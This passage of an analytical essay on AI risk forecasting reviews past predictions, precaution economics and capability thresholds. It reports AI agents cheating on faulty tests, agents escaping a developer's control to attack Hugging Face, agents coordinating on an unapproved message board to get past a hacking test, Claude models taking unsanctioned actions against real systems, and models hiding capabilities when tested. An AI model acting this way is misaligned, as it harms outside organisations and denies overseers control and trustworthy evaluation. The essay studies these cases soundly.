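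The difference between 4% and 94% also overstates the effect of a single bad example. In a later experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, 44% of agents running the same model cheated when they could see none, and 96% did when they could see one. The effect is still large, and it was larger for GPT-4.1, whose cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, so the averages mainly describe that model.

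Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, we can't infer how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The experiments do show that a model can appear honest when tested alone but cheat when placed among other agents.

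Several incidents in 2026 affected outsiders. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test.

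Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, so they may have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. That excuse is weaker for a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

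The Claude models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and all of these were hacking tests, where break-ins are most likely. Still, the Hugging Face attack closely fits the 2016 description of reward hacking, because the agents pursued a test result by means nobody intended. Specification gaming has reached the second stage of arrival, a harmful incident.

### Catastrophic loss of control

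The third stage would be a catastrophe in which AI systems act against people's wishes on a large scale and nobody can stop them. This has not occurred. Anthropic judged the risk from its own models as of July 2026 to be low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or on alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended.

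The three METR reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

The "low risk" label therefore holds only as long as the models are not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic's own case also depends on this condition. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. At the pace METR reported in November, task-length horizons would have grown about two and a half times between mid-July and early December, so a judgment about July's models may not apply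 to their successors.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider loss of control urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. Cotra also says the science of loss of control is at an early stage and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If that is right, a confident forecast of centuries was never justified, nor would one of two years be.

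### The five-year outlook of 2018

Three years after Ng's remark, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described how people might use AI to attack others in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was "plausible in the next 5 years", because they wanted to identify the attacks "we are likely to see soon if adequate defenses are not developed". They said their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and warned that some might not be possible in five years. It is therefore fair to check whether the scenarios happened, but not to assume that Brundage and colleagues were wrong about those that didn't.

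The five years ended in February 2023. The table covers seven of the 19 types of attack on their list, chosen because public reports make the outcomes reasonably easy to check.

| Scenario | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, personalised fraud | Criminals reportedly used a cloned voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy firm in 2019, and language models could write convincing messages by 2022 | On time for a first incident |
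| Automated discovery of software flaws | Research tools existed, but Google announced an AI agent's first discovery of an exploitable flaw in widely used software in November 2024 | On time for prototypes, late for practical use |
| AI that carries out much of a hacking campaign | Anthropic reported such a campaign in November 2025 | Late by more than two years |
| Attacks by drone swarms | Israel's army reportedly used one in Gaza in May 2021 | On time for first use, by a state |
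| State surveillance to suppress dissent | Police in Xinjiang, in western China, were already using software that flagged people for investigation and detention | On time, but already under way |
| Realistic fake videos of national leaders | A crude fake of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender appeared in March 2022 | On time for a first incident, with little effect |
| Personalised disinformation in swing districts | No known campaign that relied on AI by the deadline | Late at best |

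Four of the seven had clearly reached a first use or incident by the deadline. Some successes were bound to occur, because the list covered things that already existed or were plausible soon, and Brundage and colleagues noted that some of the attacks were already happening in a limited form. Only the surveillance in Xinjiang involved large-scale harm by the deadline. In one of their fictional stories, criminals use AI to spread ransomware to hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. Nothing like that has happened so far.

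The hacking campaign was late because AI systems were not yet good enough to run it. Companies and governments improved their defences over those years, but the condition about defences doesn't explain the delay in this or the other late items. Prevention would be a better explanation if capable tools had existed in 2022 and attackers had tried them and failed.

### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

When he made the Mars remark, Ng said he was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialisation had. The most famous estimate of jobs at risk came from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), published two years earlier. It estimated that 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs, was in occupations at high risk of automation. It described these occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

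For "The Future of Employment", Frey and Osborne started with the 70 occupations they felt most confident about classifying. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled each one as fully automatable or not, based on whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks given enough data. They then described 702 occupations by nine variables, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical model to predict the labels from those variables. The model gave each occupation a probability of being automatable, and they classed anything above 0.7 as high risk.

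To check the model, the researchers trained it on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the rest. It ranked an occupation they had labelled automatable above one they had labelled not automatable about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it shows only that the model reproduced the researchers' opinions, including any mistakes about what machines would be able to do.

The estimate was also about capability, and the paper made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition of the labour market". Readers often took it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would vanish. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) restated it as 47% of jobs "at risk of automation", which is easy to misread in the same way.

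As a forecast of job losses, it looks far too early. The first decade ended in 2023, and studies from 2026 are still looking for effects among the young:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount.
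- In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, according to a report by Head Topics.

The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two, because a weak job market for young workers could explain some of the apparent effect of AI. The American gap is large enough to take seriously, but it concerns one age group in some occupations. The longer version of the label, "two decades", does not run out until 2033.

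Automation also happened in a different order than Frey and Osborne expected. They thought transport, office support and factory work would go first, and that creative and social tasks were unlikely to be automated within a decade or two. They gave developers of software applications about a 4% probability of automation. Within ten years, AI systems were producing commercial illustrations and useful code, while driverless cars were still rare. The forecast about creative jobs may still be right, since AI can do some of a designer's tasks without replacing the designer, but its reasoning about what machines could do has failed.

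### Elections and fake video

Rebecca Crootof, who made the cocktail bet about deepfakes, also co-wrote the malicious-use report with 25 other people. Official warnings were more careful. In January 2019, the US intelligence agencies told Congress that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum warned that false information might radically disrupt elections in several countries over the next two years, partly because AI had made it easy to produce.

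The 2019 forecast was about attempts, and it has held up. The 2024 forecast used the word "may", so no outcome could refute it. However, few fakes appeared in that year's elections, and the upheaval did not happen.

The most plausible exceptions involved audio rather than video. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party came second, about five points behind, and nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won.

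A case from Gabon suggests that forecasters may have been watching for the wrong harm from deepfakes. At the end of 2018, after months of illness, President Ali Bongo appeared in a video that looked odd, and opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Analysts subsequently found no good evidence of forgery, so the suspicion of a fake may have done more damage than most actual fakes. It is hard to know how much the suspicion mattered, since Bongo's absence had already caused a political crisis.

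### Behaviour and adoption

These cases suggest that model behaviours have tended to appear sooner than sceptics expected, while harms that require institutions to adopt the technology have arrived later than the people warning of them expected. This makes sense because researchers can observe a behaviour as soon as they have trained and tested a model, whereas a company that wants to replace its staff has to buy the system, reorganise the work and deal with customers, unions and regulators.

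The pattern may partly reflect who made the forecasts. The labels on model behaviour came mostly from sceptics, who tend to give long dates, while those on jobs and elections came mostly from people warning about the risks, who tend to give short ones. Frey and Osborne provide a check on this because they made both kinds of forecast in one paper. They were too slow about what machines could create and, at least on the common reading, too fast about what employers would do with machines. That supports the pattern, though it is only one paper.

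Several cases don't fit the pattern of institutions adopting technology slowly. Police in Xinjiang adopted automated surveillance without delay because they had the money and wanted the system, and the people it harmed had no way to object. AI companies' revenue, which depends on adoption, also grew faster than forecasters expected. Institutions are probably slow mainly when many separate parties have to agree, or when those who would lose can resist.

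Automated hacking is an exception to the other half of the pattern, because it is a capability of the model yet came later than the 2018 outlook suggested. British officials' more cautious forecasts of it have held up only narrowly or are now in doubt, so whether it came early or late depends on which forecast we use. Large-scale deepfake fraud also took years, even though criminals need no institution's permission, because they had cheaper methods that worked well enough.

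How soon a loss of control could occur may depend on whether AI systems must be given access or can take it. If a catastrophe requires companies and governments to hand AI systems control of important infrastructure, slow adoption should delay it, as it has delayed mass unemployment. But Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents, and slow adoption will offer much less protection if AI systems become able to take the access they need.

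## What a wrong label costs when setting priorities for AI

Nobody knows when AI systems will be able to take that kind of access, but governments and companies have to decide now which safeguards to build first. If a label places a risk too far in the future, they won't be ready when it arrives, and if it places the risk too soon, they put money and attention into a problem that could have waited or was never real. The best evidence on the consequences of these mistakes comes from health and environmental regulation, where many of the warnings are decades old.

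### Missed warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not ban all types until 1999. Governments acted faster on CFCs, agreeing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the first warning. The agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually visible, soon felt and borne by known parties, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are harder to trace.

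These cases can't show how often a warning deserves action, because people had ignored all of these warnings. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves for the second volume, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and there was since "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real.

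| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The other three false alarms were a feared return of swine flu in 1976, the supposed danger of irradiated food, and a crop disease that led the US government to have farmers plant too much maize.

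It is fair to object that people sympathetic to precaution chose the 14 hazards. The 88 cases came largely from writers who oppose precautionary regulation, so any bias there is more likely to be in how Hansen and Tickner sorted them. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that an earlier version of the study labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of a real dioxin risk. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

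The figure of four out of 88 is also easy to misread, because only 32 cases ended up as either a real risk or a false alarm, and false alarms are one in eight of those. If half of the disputed cases turn out to be false alarms, the share rises to 20 in 64, or 31%. The definition also leaves out the MMR scare, which was a false alarm in the ordinary sense and led many British parents to avoid the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but their study can't establish the ratio because they did not count missed warnings in the same way.

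The harm an error does matters as much as how often it happens. In January 1976 a new flu strain, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme that December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths. This rare nerve disorder was more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came, and the programme cost roughly $225 million, including lawsuits.

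Even so, the gamble was not obviously a bad one. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. A programme that could prevent such a loss would be worth $225 million if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3% to 6%. (This ignores inflation and assumes that the vaccine prevents all the damage. If it prevents half, the figures double.)

One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer. This would have let production, which harmed nobody, go ahead without the injections, which did cause harm. Other officials thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people began falling ill. In 1957 the outbreak had come earlier than expected, and health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before it became massive. The choice therefore depended on lead time as well as on the chance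 of a pandemic.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a simple rule for lead time, named after Michele Mosca, who co-writes the annual survey on quantum computers. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. The reason is that an attacker can copy encrypted data today and wait for a machine that can read it. If $x$ is the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years needed to change the system, and $z$ the years until the threat arrives, it is already too late when

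$$x + y > z$$

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years and needs five years to change its encryption. Suppose also that the quantum computer is 12 years away, close to the survey's even-odds date. Since 10 + 5 is more than 12, the hospital is already too late to protect everything. Records from the first two years will no longer need to be secret when the computer arrives, but those from the next three years will be exposed. Starting now is still worthwhile, because each year of delay exposes another year of records.

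A company whose data loses its value within a year, like the hospital, needs five years to change its systems, but 1 + 5 is 6, so it has six years to spare. Mosca's label for the quantum computer, "medium-term threat", is the same for both, but the hospital needs to start today and the company has time. Both can estimate $x$ and can often shorten $y$ by spending more, but nobody knows $z$.

Most AI safeguards have no obvious equivalent of $x$, but openly released models come close. Developers cannot recall them, so a safeguard ready in 2031 will do nothing about copies people downloaded in 2027.

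### A ten-year label and a five-year safeguard

Mosca's inequality uses a single number for the arrival date, but that date is uncertain, and for AI the uncertainty can matter more than the central estimate.

Suppose experts think there are even odds that a dangerous AI capability will exist within ten years, and a safeguard against it takes five years to build. Anyone who reads the label as a fixed date will see five years to spare. To find the chance that the capability arrives first, we need to know how far off the estimate might be. It is reasonable to assume that the error is a multiple, so that arriving in half the time is as likely as taking twice as long. This gives a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve:

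$$P(T < t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\ln k}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the time until arrival, $m$ is the median of ten years, $k$ is the factor that corresponds to one standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $k$ is 2, the capability has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between year 5 and year 20. If $k$ is 3, the two-thirds range runs from about year 3 to year 30. The table gives the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready.

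| Spread | Work starts today | Work starts in one year | Work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 16% | 23% | 50% |
| Factor of 3 | 26% | 32% | 50% |

Suppose the loss from being unprepared would be ten times the cost of preparing early. Preparing early is then worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of preventing that loss.

By this test, the five-year project is worth starting today. Compared with waiting five years, starting now lowers the chance of being unprepared by 34 percentage points if the spread is a factor of 2, and by 24 if it is a factor of 3. But the project can't help if the capability arrives within five years, so a risk of 16% or 26% remains. Only a measure that works at once, such as limiting who can use the most capable models, could cover that period. If such a measure cost a tenth as much as being unprepared, it would be worth the money with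 either spread, but it would be a waste of money if the capability were certain to arrive in exactly ten years.

Early work can also be wasted because nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like. If there is a probability $w$ that the work turns out to be useless, the 10% threshold becomes

$$\frac{10\%}{1 - w}$$

With a 50% chance of waste, the threshold is 20%. The temporary measure is no longer worthwhile at 16% but still is at 26%, and the early start on the project is worthwhile in both cases. With a 70% chance of waste, the threshold is 33%, and only the early start with the narrower spread still exceeds the threshold, by less than a percentage point. A chance that the whole risk is a false alarm has the same effect as a chance of waste.

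Some safeguards are much more likely to be wasted than others. Filters designed around one kind of AI model may be useless for the next, while checking orders for synthetic DNA or repairing the software that runs a water supply will be useful whatever kind of model comes next.

In this example, waiting a year to learn more raises the chance of being unprepared by about seven percentage points with the narrower spread and six with the wider one. If being unprepared costs ten times as much as the safeguard, the expected loss from waiting is roughly 70% or 60% of the safeguard's cost, respectively. The delay is worthwhile only if what people learn in that year is likely to save more than that.

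The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration. For a catastrophe that killed millions of people, the ratio might be a thousand to one or more, which would put the threshold at 0.1% or lower. Forecasters have no track record of distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% one, so almost any frightening warning would pass the test. The test is not much use at such ratios, and the question becomes which of many possible projects should get the limited money and staff.

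### Present harms and the evidence dilemma

Some people think distant AI risks already get too much attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly because of the danger of losing control. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harms already happening. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

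There is a good economic argument for putting present harms first. Their victims already exist, researchers can measure whether a remedy works, and there is little danger of preparing for something that never comes. Suppose a programme prevents £2 of present harm for every £1 spent. For the same £1, the temporary measure in the example prevents £1.60 of harm on average if the spread is a factor of 2, and £2.60 if it is a factor of 3. The present harm should therefore come first only in the first case, although the label is "ten years" in both.

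It is less clear that attention to distant risks takes attention away from present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion but little evidence about research budgets or legislators' time, which are more limited than a person's capacity for worry.

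Institutions seem to make some trade-offs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new edition is meant to complement other assessments that deal with those subjects, so its narrower scope may reflect a division of labour rather than neglect. The emerging risks it covers aren't all distant, since they include AI-enabled fraud and fake sexual images.

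People on the other side of the dispute argue that waiting for evidence leaves less time to prepare. Aviation became safe partly because engineers learned from each crash. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, so nobody could learn from the first one. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

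The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments may lock in ineffective or even harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and it lists the timeframe of emerging risks among the topics that lack evidence.

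Governments can be slow to undo a mistaken rule, which makes the dilemma worse. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving new uses of irradiation until the early 1980s, about 15 years later. The delay probably did consumers little harm, since better hygiene could achieve much the same result. Hansen and Tickner discuss this case, but still suggest that mistaken rules are easy to undo because people soon notice over-regulation.

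### Resilience instead of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore want governments to rely less on forecasts and more on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their suggestions include stronger cyber defences, better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

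They also argue against keeping powerful models in a few hands. They think such a policy would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They would put most defences against misuse downstream of the model. To stop fraudulent emails, for instance, they would rather improve the filters that catch them than build a model that refuses to write them, because the model cannot tell whether an ordinary marketing email is part of a fraud.

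The arithmetic supports part of this case. Suppose better computer security would protect a hospital against four independent risks, each with a 3% chance of arriving in the next few years. None reaches the 10% threshold alone, but the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. The hospital can justify the work without knowing which risk will come first. In the AI attacks of autumn 2026, for example, the agents mostly exploited old weaknesses that organisations could have repaired at any time.

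However, resilience has lead times too. A country can't train nurses or replace old control systems in the month after an attack, so somebody still has to judge how soon the work must be done. Resilience also assumes that people can recover from the first failure, which is safe to assume for most fraud and cyber attacks but doubtful for an engineered pandemic or AI systems that nobody can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the loss-of-control scenario speculative and expect people to keep control of AI by fairly ordinary means. Their disagreement with Bengio and others is therefore partly about how AI will develop, and a preference for resilience doesn't settle it.

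People agree more on practical measures than the dispute suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* also recommends no single line of defence, and it describes resilience as necessary because other safeguards will not prevent every incident.

### Capability thresholds

AI developers have also tried replacing dates with capability thresholds, which are conditional labels with an action attached. For example, a developer promises to add stronger security and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, most of which rely on such "if-then" commitments. Under OpenAI's framework, a "high" capability requires safeguards, and a "critical" one halts further development until the safeguards are strong enough.

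Thresholds have had some success, triggering the biological safeguards of 2025 without anyone having to agree on a year. But lead time is still needed, because the safeguard has to be ready when a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's biological safeguards took about 20 months. If a danger grew at the same rate as METR's task-length horizon, it would double 5.6 times in that period at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. A warning threshold would then have to be set at about 1/47 of the dangerous level, compared with about 1/7 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Setting a threshold therefore still requires a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

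Anthropic's first policy had a safety margin of this kind, equal to a sixfold scale-up of a model. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict a margin with its methods.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which it could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, so they may hide what they can do.

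Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped that threshold, which it was finding hard to rule out. It kept the old policy's higher threshold, which requires AI to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Thresholds can evidently be moved further off, just as predicted dates can. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. By the time *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, the policy had gone through nine versions.

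Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain Anthropic's reasons for the change. A developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to think, on balance, that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old commitment had an escape clause in case competitors failed to adopt similar protections. This seems a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it is also an admission that a voluntary threshold may fail when it becomes burdensome to keep.

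Many thresholds are also vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider". The scores are low partly because the field is young and the standard, which some of the same researchers had helped to write, is demanding. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company could score 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

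A threshold also covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Most frameworks focus on weapons, hacking and autonomous AI, and less on unlawful surveillance and fake sexual images, which are already causing harm. People who worry about present harms can fairly object to this.

### Probability ranges and scheduled reviews

When a date is unavoidable, experts can give a range with probabilities instead of a single label. The most useful date for planning is often an early one, such as the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival. In the ten-year example, that date is about four years away with a spread of a factor of 2, and about two and a half years away with a factor of 3. Both are sooner than the five years the safeguard needs, which a planner who saw only the median would miss.

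Experts' early dates are less reliable than their medians because they depend on the unlikely cases that people find hardest to imagine. Some survey respondents also give different dates when the question is worded differently. A planner should therefore treat the 10% date as rough and check whether the decision would be the same if that date were wrong by a year or two.

Scheduled reviews can catch some of these errors. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into every precautionary decision, so that officials have to revisit rules like those on irradiated food. Anthropic's new policy commits it to reporting on the risks from its models every three to six months. The choice of interval matters because, at the recent pace, task-length horizons would grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. In 2024, after finishing one set of evaluations three days late, the company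 lengthened the interval between them from three months to six to avoid rushed tests.

In reviews of this kind, companies still mostly assess themselves. The February 2026 policy required independent review of a report only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to ask for an outside review.

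Even a frequent and independent review can come too late if nobody has started work. Suppose a review finds that the date by which a capability has a 10% chance of arriving has moved from eight years away to three, and the safeguard takes five years to build. An organisation that began two years ago can still finish in time, but one that waited for the review will have to rely on temporary measures for at least two years.
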